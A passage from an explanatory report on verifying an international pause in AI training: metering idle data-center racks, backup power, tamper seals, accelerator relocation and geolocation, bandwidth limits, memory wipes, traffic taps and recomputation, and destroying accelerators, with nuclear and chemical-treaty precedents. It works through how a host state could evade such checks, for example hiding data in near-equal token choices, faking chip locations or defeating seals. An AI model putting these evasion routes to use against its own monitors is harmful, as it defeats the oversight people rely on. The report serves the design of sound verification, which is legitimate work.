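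A residual load of 2 percent is also optimistic unless the agreement requires the host to turn off more than its accelerators. At Meta's 150-megawatt site, the network that connects the accelerators uses 8 to 9 percent of the power, and supporting servers and storage use about a tenth as much as the accelerator racks. If the host left all of this equipment on, the residual load would be about 24 megawatts. If 10 percent of that load were unexplained, the host could use that power to run 48 GB200 racks and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days.

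### Metering the racks separately

The 200 kilowatts is hard to detect because the inspectors are measuring it as part of a larger total. They would do better to measure the accelerator racks separately, where the reading should be zero if the accelerators are off.

Meta's design has suitable places for the meters. Power enters through main switchboards, each rated at about 3 megawatts, and passes through smaller switchboards to panels that feed the racks. Each panel can carry 197.5 kilowatts, almost exactly the amount in doubt. A 100-megawatt site built this way would have roughly 500 panels. If the host ran its secret accelerators from one panel, the meter would show a full load where there should be none. Spreading them across several panels would do little to hide them, since a single H100 server would add more than 8 kilowatts when working, and almost 2 when idle, to a panel that should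 read zero.

Inspectors would want to fit their own current sensors around the cables, because the host controls the meters already in the racks. Ardestani and colleagues also found that the racks' power supplies consistently overstated consumption and that sensors at the panels were more accurate. A panel sensor covers several racks at once, but this isn't a problem if they should all be off.

A problem arises if a panel also feeds equipment that has to stay on. Meta's halls mix accelerator racks with network, storage and cooling equipment, so the host would have to move the permitted equipment to separate panels or let inspectors meter the racks one by one.

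After that, the unexplained 200 kilowatts must be on the panels that supply permitted equipment. If 20 panels carry 100 kilowatts each, the unexplained 10 percent averages 10 kilowatts per panel, or about one H100 server. Inspectors could then open every rack on those panels, compare the contents with an agreed equipment list and seal the doors. They would then know that no accelerators were connected to those circuits, although they still could not explain every kilowatt.

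### Generators and batteries

An electricity company's meter can read zero while the accelerators behind it are still running. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. It concludes that US authorities couldn't quickly and lawfully stop an out-of-control AI by cutting its electricity, and that disconnecting a site from the grid is at best a weak backstop.

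Someone watching only the grid could mistake data centers' switch to backup power for a mass shutdown. In northern Virginia, about 70 data centers switched to backup power when a high-voltage line failed in July 2024, and about 40 did so in February 2025, according to the blog MishTalk. Vercellino and colleagues cite a finding by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation that demand in the 2024 event fell by 1.5 gigawatts within 82 seconds. In another event near Washington, 3.1 gigawatts of data center demand moved to backup in about 30 seconds, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*.

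Companies use their generators for more than accidents. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators so that households could have more of the grid's power (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Some sites barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that use on-site generation as their main supply. A smaller off-grid site in Virginia ran on diesel when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has both gas turbines and batteries, according to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026).

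Backup fuel could easily power the secret 200-kilowatt run, which would use about 280 megawatt-hours over 58 days. A 100-megawatt site that keeps enough diesel for 24 hours at full load can generate 2,400 megawatt-hours, more than eight times that amount. Batteries are a smaller worry because a set that can carry the whole site for five minutes could supply 200 kilowatts for less than two days before it needed recharging.

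The meters must be between the racks and every source of power, including the batteries. In Meta's layout, meters at the panels that feed the racks would meet this condition as long as no rack has another supply. To check for one, inspectors would trace the cables and look for batteries inside the racks. They could also seal the fuel valves on the large generators, record the engines' running hours and leave the host a small generator for fire protection and security.

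Backup power also weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that an operator can shut everything down from one point. Meta's site has five buildings, each with four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards, for a total of 60. Disconnecting the site from the grid would leave any generators and batteries available. Shutting it down at the switchboards would mean locking all 60 and checking that no cable bypassed them.

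### Heat, cameras and seals

Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so inspectors can use temperature and coolant sensors to check the power meters. The rate at which coolant removes heat equals its mass flow rate times its specific heat times its rise in temperature. Removing 200 kilowatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes a flow of about 5 liters per second.

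The sensors have to be close to the racks. A cooling system that removes 100 megawatts with a 10-degree rise circulates about 2,400 liters of water per second. If it kept that flow during the shutdown, the hidden accelerators would warm the water by only 0.02 degrees, which an ordinary sensor would miss. On a branch that serves one 50-kilowatt rack, the rise would be 10 degrees. Better still, the inspectors could seal each branch's valve shut, so that any liquid-cooled rack the host turned on would soon overheat. This wouldn't work at the Meta site, where cooling units beside the racks release the heat into the hall's air. Inspectors there could place temperature sensors behind the racks or look along the rows with an infrared camera.

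Ordinary cameras are most useful where people would have to go to undo the shutdown, such as switch rooms, hall doors, loading docks, generator yards and storage areas. They show whether anyone has touched a breaker or opened a crate, but not whether current is flowing. They also need their own power supply, since the shutdown may cut the circuit that feeds them. To stop the host from substituting old footage, each camera could sign its images with a cryptographic key kept inside a sealed case. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, already runs monitoring on a comparable scale. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

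A tamper-indicating seal shows that someone has opened a door or a crate, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Inspectors could put seals on breaker handles, panel doors, coolant valves, rack doors and storage containers. Simple metal or plastic seals are cheap, and inspectors check them by eye or take them away for examination. Other seals use a loop of optical fiber with a random pattern, which inspectors photograph at installation and compare later. Electronic seals can record the time of an opening or report it at once. Breakers need seals that report at once, because a prohibited run could be over long before anyone came to inspect a broken metal seal. Boards stored in another city could have cheaper seals and less frequent visits.

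A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Roger Johnston tested more than 200 types of seal over many years and found ways to defeat all of them, often within minutes and with simple tools. Defeating a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it without leaving signs that the usual inspection would catch. The results depended heavily on how carefully inspectors examined the seals, so better training and procedures could help as much as a more expensive device. There is no comparable body of published tests for seals on accelerator racks, so the parties to an agreement shouldn't assume a detection rate until a hostile team has tried to defeat the chosen seal in a real data hall.

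Detection also depends on how many seals inspectors check. With four servers to a rack, 200 H100s would occupy about seven racks. Suppose inspectors visit monthly, check a random tenth of the rack seals and recognize 90 percent of the broken or counterfeit seals they check. The chance of catching at least one of the seven compromised seals is only 48 percent per visit, or 73 percent over the two visits that fit into a 58-day run. If inspectors checked every seal, they would almost certainly catch at least one, unless the host's method of defeating the seals worked equally well on all seven.

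The sensors will also raise false alarms. If each of 500 panel meters gives one false reading a year, inspectors will face about ten a week. Ignoring alarms that a heat sensor doesn't confirm would miss more real restarts. If each device catches 95 percent of them, requiring both would catch only about 90 percent. It would be safer for inspectors to check the cameras and visit the panel after any single alarm, and to challenge the host immediately if two devices raise the alarm.

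Satellites could help confirm that a large site stays off. Images can show idle cooling fans, an absence of vapor from cooling towers and an empty parking lot, while infrared sensors can pick up waste heat. Satellites would probably reveal a full restart that lasted days, but they could miss a run of a few hours if it happened between passes or under cloud. They wouldn't reveal the 200-kilowatt cheat, which is far below the 10-megawatt boundary for finding hidden sites. They are most valuable if the host expels the inspectors, because they don't need its permission to keep working.

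### Shut-down nuclear sites

States have monitored idle nuclear facilities for decades, and some of those facilities later restarted. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures by the strongest nuclear inspection system in each of three categories of treaty, but weaker predecessors did fail. An earlier IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, including in Iraq, which came close to building a weapon. Meters and seals in a declared data center would similarly miss accelerators running in an undeclared one.

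North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon shows how quickly a host can reverse a shutdown. Under the Agreed Framework it signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium-producing reactor and the plant that separated plutonium from the spent fuel. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze with seals and cameras for eight years. On December 12, 2002, North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze. Later that month it broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The reactor was running again by the end of February 2003, about 11 weeks after the announcement.

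North Korea went further in a second shutdown. It closed the reactor in July 2007, began removing equipment to disable it that November, and blew up its cooling tower in June 2008. In April 2009 it expelled the inspectors again, and within two weeks it announced that it was separating plutonium from the fuel rods. The reactor itself stayed off much longer. North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart it, and satellite images showed signs of operation that August. Disabling the reactor seems to have added some delay, but nobody outside North Korea knows how much of the four-year gap was due to technical work rather than a decision to wait.

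In both cases, the seals and cameras gave a prompt and unmistakable warning. The warning was useful partly because the Yongbyon reactor makes only about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. A host that reconnects 100,000 accelerators could finish a prohibited run the same day. An agreement that relied on open breakers would therefore give other states far less time to respond than they had with North Korea, even if its sensors worked perfectly.

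The United States and Russia had a better outcome with their plutonium-production reactors. Their September 1997 agreement barred both countries from restarting reactors they had already closed, 14 in the United States and 10 in Russia, and let each country's monitors visit the other's closed reactors. Three more Russian reactors kept operating because they supplied heat and electricity to nearby cities. Russia closed two of them in 2008 and the last in 2010, after the United States helped pay for replacement power plants. None of the 27 is known to have restarted. Most were old, and neither country needed more plutonium, so this success is weak evidence of how well monitoring would work on hardware that the host badly wants to use.

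Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, are a closer match for accelerators because they are numerous, modular and easy to move. Under its 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed roughly 13,000 of them and stored them at its Natanz site under IAEA monitoring. It could take machines out of storage to replace ones that failed. Inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had completed the required steps. About 1,000 centrifuges stayed installed at a second site, Fordow, but Iran agreed not to enrich uranium there.

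The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In November 2019 Iran announced that it would resume enrichment at Fordow, and did so within days, using machines already in place. It stopped giving the IAEA access to its camera recordings in February 2021 and removed many of the cameras in June 2022. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, so it could no longer account for all the machines made since its monitoring stopped. If a host blocked the cameras in an idle data center for even a month, inspectors would face a similar gap. Before relying on the seals again, they would have to recount the accelerators and check a new sample against the fingerprints from the baseline.

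## Confirming that relocated accelerators arrived and do only permitted work

Relocated accelerators stay in use, so inspectors have to check both that the same accelerators reached the new site and that they do only permitted work there. Inspectors can check the arrival much as they would for any dangerous or valuable cargo. Checking the work is harder, because an inspector can't tell what an accelerator is computing by looking at it.

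Under the MIRI draft, a large data center could stay where it is and remain privately owned if its owner accepted monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues expect that consolidating the hardware could take longer than finding the large sites, since the receiving sites may first need more capacity.

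### From one site to the other

The draft requires a state to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international. The treaty's technical body must approve the transfer before it begins, and inspectors may watch it. If the accelerators are going abroad, both states agree on the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. The draft doesn't specify the practical details, but a transfer of 100,000 H100s might plausibly go as follows.

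The site's 12,500 servers would fill about 125 trucks, each carrying about 100 servers, or 800 accelerators. During the notice period, inspectors can compare the host's list with the register and look at the destination. If the new hall has power and cooling for only 60,000 accelerators, they can ask, before anything moves, where the other 40,000 are going.

On loading day, inspectors would check a sample of boards against the fingerprints from the baseline, record which boards go into which crate, and seal the crates. They would also need to watch everything else that leaves the building. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile as they left certain former missile plants, and X-ray some of them. An H100 fits in a backpack, so inspectors at a data center would have to check people and bags as well.

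The most damaging loss in transit would be a whole truck. Its 800 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks, while the eight from a single missing server would need ten years. The host could also use an unplanned stop to swap good boards for replicas, so a late arrival deserves as much attention as a broken seal. Satellite trackers would help, but the host could jam them or feed them a false position, and an inspector riding with each convoy would be harder to fool.

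At the destination, inspectors would examine the seals, count the boards and test some of them. A random sample of 298 boards would have a 91 percent chance of including at least one from any particular truck. Testing three from every truck, or 375 in all, would be better because it would certainly expose a truck full of replicas, provided the tests never miss one. It would also have a 98 percent chance of detecting substitution if 1 percent of the boards had been replaced, spread evenly across the trucks.

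The two sides would then reconcile their records, so that every board that left is listed as received, damaged or still in transit. Broken accelerators stay on the register, so the host has to deliver the wreckage of any that break on the way. Inspectors should finish reconciling the records for each truck within a day or so. If they waited for the last truck and the move took five weeks, the accelerators from a truck that vanished on the first day could by then be close to finishing a prohibited run.

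In an emergency, the draft lets a state move accelerators for safety or security reasons before notifying the technical body, provided it does so "as soon as practicable". The body then verifies what happened. A fire or flood could make such a move necessary, but 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only three days once installed. A fixed notification deadline, such as 24 hours, would make it harder for a host to fake an emergency.

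### Checking location from a distance

Inspectors also need to know that the accelerators have not been moved since they arrived. Cameras and recounts can show this on site. Between visits, inspectors could estimate an accelerator's location from the time it takes to respond to a message.

A trusted server sends the accelerator a random number to sign with its device key and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the accelerator is at most 100 kilometers away by fiber. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. The host can make the accelerator seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem nearer than the fastest available signal allows. Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast as light in fiber, so an inspector who suspects the host of using radio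 would allow for 150 kilometers.

Location estimates are less exact on real networks, since every 0.1 milliseconds of unexplained delay adds about 10 kilometers of uncertainty. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually show whether an accelerator had left the country, but not whether it was still in the right building. It also would not show who was using the accelerator, which matters when customers rent it remotely.

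The delay also shows only where the key is, which may not be where the board is. A host that managed to extract a key could put it in a small device at the permitted site and run the accelerator elsewhere. Voltgrid News reports that an opponent with enough resources could fake a chip's location.

NVIDIA has begun using this kind of tool against smuggling. Reuters reported in December 2025, according to TechInformed, that the company had privately shown customers optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in, partly from its response times. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which already covered more than 100,000 accelerators. Even if all of those were B200s, they would make up only about 1 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents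 that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

NVIDIA did not announce a start date or say which models the requirement covers. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports work only on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H100. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites to check on its products. It plans to apply new US remote-access rules worldwide, and Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that these rules particularly affect businesses in Malaysia and Singapore.

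Rival states would need a more neutral system than NVIDIA's. NVIDIA says a small program on each server sends data to the company's cloud service, so the host runs the software and an American company receives the results. China would have reason to distrust those results, and the tool doesn't cover Huawei's accelerators. A treaty version would need timing servers that each side controls, and inspectors would still have to visit any accelerator that stopped responding, because it might be broken, switched off or gone.

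### Why the same hardware can train and run models

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. To run a model, which is called inference, accelerators multiply the user's input by the weights to produce the next piece of text, or token. To train one, they do the same multiplication on example text, compare the result with the right answer, calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust the weights slightly. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. Almost all of these operations are matrix multiplications, so hardware that is good at one task is usually good at the other.

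Reinforcement learning makes training and inference even harder to separate. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the accelerators adjust the weights to favor the successful ones. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference and can take up much of the computing. A host could therefore generate the attempts at a permitted site and send them to a smaller hidden site that adjusts the weights.

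Training a model requires some things that running a finished one does not. The accelerators have to regularly exchange their adjustments to the weights and keep the partly trained weights from one step to the next. To use the new model elsewhere, the host also has to copy the finished weights out of the site. Inspectors can make all three difficult.

### Narrow connections

The MIRI draft would let the technical body restrict the bandwidth between accelerators, so that they could serve customers but not train a model together. How low the limit has to be depends on the model and the training method. For example, training a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the accelerators process four million tokens at each step, training takes 600,000 steps. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and at each step the machines exchange adjustments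 to the weights of about the same total size.

A pod is a small group of closely linked servers. If each accelerator in a pod of 256 H100s produces 400 tokens a second for customers, at four bytes a token, the pod sends out only 3.3 megabits of text per second. The table shows how different limits on each pod's outgoing connection would affect a training run spread over many pods. The times cover only exchanging data, not computing.

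| Limit per pod | Capacity compared with text traffic | Time to send 140 GB once | Whole run, exchanging every step | Whole run, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits/s | 7,600 times | 45 seconds | 10 months | 15 hours |
| 1 gigabit/s | 300 times | 19 minutes | 21 years | 16 days |
| 10 megabits/s | 3 times | 31 hours | 2,100 years | 4 years |

The last column matters because published training methods already let groups of machines work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, with some loss of efficiency. If the host used such a method, a limit of 25 gigabits per second, the threshold in the MIRI draft for counting servers as one cluster, would achieve almost nothing. A limit of 10 megabits per second would delay the host for about four years, or one year if it also compressed the adjustments to four bits each.

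Such a narrow connection leaves little room for images, logs or the formatting around each answer. Cankaya (2026) treats what enters and leaves an AI data center as an open research question in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft that describes a complete monitoring system for existing data centers. Negotiators would need measurements from real sites before choosing a limit.

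Limits on communication between pods also don't prevent training within a single pod. A pod of 256 H100s, with its fast internal links intact, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 113 days.

### Wiping the memory

To stop a pod from training on its own, inspectors could regularly erase everything in its memory, without having to trust the host. An inspector's device would send the pod enough random data to fill its memory, then request randomly chosen pieces of it. The host can't compress random data, so if it had kept its partly trained weights, the pod would not have had room for all the data and would fail some of the requests.

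The pod in the example has about 84 terabytes of memory, counting 80 gigabytes in each accelerator and 2 terabytes in each server. If the host secretly kept 140 gigabytes of it, about one piece in 600 would be missing, and 1,800 random requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing piece.

The host might store the missing pieces on another machine and fetch them when asked. Cankaya notes that reading local memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching from another server takes one or two microseconds more, so a strict deadline could reveal this. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Disconnecting the pod from everything except the inspector's device would be simpler.

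Filling 84 terabytes through one 400-gigabit-per-second connection takes 28 minutes, which fits Cankaya's estimate of tens of minutes for a whole pod. Filling solid-state drives takes hours, so it may be easier to remove them and load the permitted model over the network after each wipe.

The host's best countermeasure is to copy its partly trained weights out of the pod before a wipe and load them again afterward. The wipes defeat this if:

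B × T < S

Here B is the rate at which the pod can send data out, T is the time between wipes, and S is the size of what the host has to save. With 140 gigabytes to save and a 1-gigabit connection, inspectors would have to wipe the pod every 19 minutes. With a 10-megabit connection they could wait 31 hours, and a 28-minute wipe once a day would take up only 2 percent of the host's computing time. If the host could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, inspectors would have to wipe the pod about every eight hours, which would take up 6 percent.

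*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping memory every few minutes to erase new weights before the host finishes sending them to the servers that would run them. By Cankaya's figures, a pod would then spend most of its time being wiped, so the proposal needs a much faster way to fill memory. Wiping less often and using a slower connection seems more practical.

The same essay suggests that any one of its measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its guess is that a workaround would take at least a year to develop, unless AI greatly sped up the research. That exception matters because a host still allowed to run its existing models can use them to look for a workaround. Amodo has published its first experiments with memory wiping, which Cankaya describes as early-stage.

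### Recording traffic and rerunning a sample

Narrow connections and wipes make prohibited work difficult, but they don't show what the accelerators did. Cankaya's system addresses this by recording what enters and leaves each pod and checking a random sample later. A single customer's request would go through these steps:

1. The request enters the pod through an optical fiber, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A splitter, which consists of glass fibers fused together, sends a copy of the light to a network tap.
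2. The tap divides the data into groups and computes a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data change, and nobody can work backward from it to the data.
3. The host and the inspectors both receive the hashes and note the time. The host also computes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else.
4. The host keeps the traffic and writes a log of what each part of it was.
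5. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the host supplies the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data center.
6. Computers belonging to the host, the inspectors and a third party separately check the data against the hashes, then run the declared model on the request again.
7. If the computers agree, they release a minimal result, such as a pass or the hashes of the suspicious data.

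The host commits to a record before it knows which parts the inspectors will choose. If it can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the log may be false or the equipment may be faulty. Cankaya would then have the two sides investigate under a procedure agreed in advance, which the draft does not specify.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple circuits. The only parts that both sides rely on are therefore splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which they can take apart and examine. The heavy recomputation can run on an untrusted accelerator. A small trusted computer gives it the request but not the recorded answer, so a compromised accelerator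 couldn't fake a match by copying that answer.

Inspectors who rerun a host's work may get slightly different results, because accelerators round numbers as they add them. The order of the additions can change the last digits and occasionally the next word. If inspectors accept small differences, a host can hide data in them by choosing between words to which the model assigns almost equal probability. Cankaya proposes that the host log the accelerator model, the exact weights, how it divided the work, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size normally changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has built a program that uses such information to reproduce the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model, but has not yet made it efficient.

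*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that recomputation could reduce this hidden channel to below 0.01 percent. If that means a share of the text sent out, a site with 100,000 H100s could still leak about 16 kilobytes per second, or 4,000 of every 40 million tokens. That is probably too little to supply a large reinforcement-learning run elsewhere, but at that rate the host could smuggle out a finished 140-gigabyte model in 101 days. Because the leak grows with the site's output, the 0.01 percent figure is more reassuring for a small site than for a large one.

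A host in more of a hurry might smuggle out a secretly trained model by replacing whole answers with pieces of it. To send out 140 gigabytes in 30 days, it would have to falsify about 0.034 percent of the site's text. If inspectors reran 300 random answers a day, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake within the month. The reruns would take very little computing, since Cankaya assumes that a fleet of 200,000 accelerators handles about 17 billion requests a day.

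**Work that never enters the log.** Rerunning the recorded work can't show that the record is complete, so inspectors also have to compare it with what the accelerators could have done in the same time. Cankaya calls this resource accounting. Suppose the records explain 95 percent of a site's capacity. The other 5 percent equals 5,000 H100s, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days if the host could combine them. If narrow connections keep the pods apart, each pod has the equivalent of only 13 spare accelerators and would need about six years to do the same computation. But customers use less computing at night, and a pod that was half idle could finish in about seven months. Inspectors would then depend on the memory wipes. Resource accounting is one of the weaker parts of Cankaya's draft, which gives little detail on it and mentions unpublished work by others.

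The host might also bypass the tap by sending data out by radio or along the power cables. Cankaya thinks inspectors could keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second much more easily than they could eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a 140-gigabyte model would take 35 years. But that rate could also carry about 30 tokens per second, enough for a secret conversation with a model, so such leaks would matter more if the agreement banned particular uses of AI.

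### What engineers have built so far

Many of the parts have already been built for other purposes. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and record traffic on its network. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a fast network switch to remove secret messages that a sender might hide in the timing or labeling of data. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a simpler version with its functions fixed in hardware, which nobody has made.

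Amodo has compared how different kinds of network tap affect signal strength, reliability and delay. It is now studying whether simple optical splitters will work on the fastest connections inside AI clusters, where each fiber can carry 53 to 112 billion signal changes per second. If they do, inspectors could tap the links between accelerators as well as the pod's outside connection, which would help them monitor training.

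Hausenloy and Li have tested an AI inspector that uses measurements of power, memory use, clock speed and temperature to judge whether an accelerator is training or running a model. A host that knew what the inspector checked could try to imitate the pattern of permitted work, so Cankaya lists how to make such inspectors resist deception as an open problem.

Mathematical proofs might eventually replace the shared computer room. In a zero-knowledge proof, the host proves that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. Cankaya reports that the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 accelerators could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the recorded requests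 were false. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long. These proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so engineers still need a practical way to reproduce an accelerator's exact rounding with it.

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to take weeks or months to install. The design has not been built, and Cankaya published it partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. Open questions include how to install the taps securely and supply them with power.

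### Should inspectors start with inference only?

Monitoring is simplest if a site may only run trained models. The work of answering a customer's request is small enough for inspectors to rerun separately, and most of the heavy traffic stays inside each pod of closely linked accelerators. To monitor training, inspectors might have to treat an entire cluster as one unit or tap its internal links, which carry far more data.

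Starting with inference is appealing partly because companies could keep serving customers, so a pause on training would cost them less than a complete shutdown. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, describes the US and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), the scenario's verification plan starts with inference and adds verified training later.

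Lui agrees that inference-only verification is useful and could support a coordinated global pause on training. But on December 1 she warned the field against committing all or most of its technical and political effort to it. She writes that verifying training is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue under agreed limits.

Her concern applies to the MIRI draft, which permits monitored training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and allows exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Inspectors whose tools could verify only inference would have to supervise those runs in person or forbid them. If engineers finished the inference tools before starting on training verification, a pause could last longer than the governments intended because nobody could check a limited restart.

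An inference-only rule can also permit too much, because existing models can write code for AI research and generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning. Inspectors can check objectively whether a model is on the approved list, but deciding whether its answers served a prohibited purpose takes judgment. Cankaya would let inspectors recheck old records with better software, so a host could not be sure that a disguise that worked today would escape detection later.

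One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred heavy limits on the supply of accelerators, and thought these could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Such limits would also leave inspectors fewer working accelerators to monitor.

It still seems sensible for engineers to work on verifying inference first, since those tools are closer to working and much of the equipment would also help verify training. That order is less convincing as a plan for an agreement that starts soon. David (in Somerville) thinks a pause today would probably require closing data centers, and argues that a treaty would be cheaper and more likely if the tools were closer to ready.

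How long such a shutdown lasted would depend on which tools the parties accepted. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests its measures might take around a year to put in place. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two to five years for developing strong security features inside chips, and think fitting them to existing accelerators could take another one or two years. A state that insisted on the chip-based features might therefore keep its rival's accelerators idle for most of their useful lives.

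### Converted chemical-weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the closest precedent for switching prohibited facilities to permitted work. Its members declared 97 chemical-weapons production facilities, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses.

The convention allowed conversion only in exceptional cases, when a state showed a compelling need and the conference of all members approved its request. The converted plant had to be no easier to turn to weapons production than an ordinary civilian plant. In practice, the state had to destroy the specialized equipment and remove the features that made the buildings suitable for weapons work.

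Inspectors had the right to enter the plant at any time for ten years after they certified the conversion. They could look at every area and piece of equipment and take samples to test for prohibited chemicals and their breakdown products. The convention's executive council would then decide what monitoring should continue. The original deadline for conversions was 2003, but members changed the rules after Libya joined in 2004 so that it could convert a plant at Rabta to make medicines.

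Relocated accelerators could not meet the convention's main condition. The owner of a chemical plant can destroy some of its equipment and still make medicines or fertilizer, but an accelerator uses the same circuits for training and inference, so the host could return it to prohibited work by loading different software. Inspectors can make this harder by separating the pods and narrowing the connections between them, but the host could restore those connections far more quickly than a chemical company could rebuild a production line.

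Chemical inspectors can also look for the traces that production leaves in pipes and drains. A training run leaves files, which the host can delete, so inspectors who arrive a month later may find nothing. The hashes from a network tap partly make up for this, but they cover only traffic that passed through the tap while it was working. An unannounced visit is therefore much less useful at a data center than at a chemical plant, unless monitoring has been continuous.

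Scher and colleagues expect accelerators to stay in use for only a few years, so the host would replace most of them with faster models during ten years of monitoring. Inspectors would have to add each delivery to the baseline and recalculate the limits on connections and the time between wipes. A pod of 256 B200s, for example, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 50 days, less than half the time 256 H100s would need.

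## Destroying accelerators: what it achieves and how to make it irreversible

Inspectors can stop monitoring an accelerator once it has been shredded, whereas they have to monitor a relocated one for as long as it works. Greenblatt relied on this difference when he proposed that the US and China each destroy a fraction of their accelerators once AI reaches some agreed level of capability. He thought a well-executed comprehensive agreement would probably be better, since it would leave the hardware available for safety research and ordinary business. But it is harder to check that working accelerators aren't advancing AI than to check that they have been destroyed. Greenblatt also pointed readers to "Cull the GPUs", a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2040 plan.

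*Notes on software-based compute-usage verification* (2025) describes destroying accelerators or switching them off as a straightforward way to verify a pause, with the drawback that they can't be used for anything else. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary by If Anyone Builds It on a draft treaty, calls gathering accelerators into monitored sites the only feasible option at present, short of destroying all existing stockpiles. It adds that gathering them would make them easier to destroy later if a state kept violating the treaty.

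Destruction is easy to verify only for the accelerators that the host hands over. Any undeclared stock survives and becomes more valuable as other countries destroy theirs. In an online discussion of AI 2040, one participant noted that a covert project with 100,000 accelerators would gain little strategic advantage while the rest of the world kept building data centers, but might gain a lot if those data centers had been dismantled.

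### What the host gives up

One person who replied to Greenblatt objected to comparing his idea with nuclear arms reduction, because warheads beyond what a country needs for deterrence do almost nothing for its economy, while even very old accelerators can do useful civilian work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* estimates that NVIDIA sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s through the end of 2024, at around $25,000 each. Destroying half of them would write off about $45 billion at the original prices, though less at today's.

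A host would want to destroy its oldest accelerators first. Epoch AI counts an A100 as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, so a host with 50,000 A100s and 50,000 H100s could destroy half its accelerators and lose only 24 percent of its computing capacity. The agreement would have to define the fraction to be destroyed in terms of computing capacity or require the host to destroy the same share of every model.

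Governments could compensate the owners. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger suggests buying out the affected companies and paying people who hand over unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. The payments could also help authorities find some smuggled accelerators.

### How quickly factories replace the losses

The computing capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, which means it doubles about every nine months. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, and few accelerators go out of service, the total stock grows at the same rate. Epoch AI separately estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which means it doubles every 8.7 months, so nine months is a reasonable figure for both sales and the stock.

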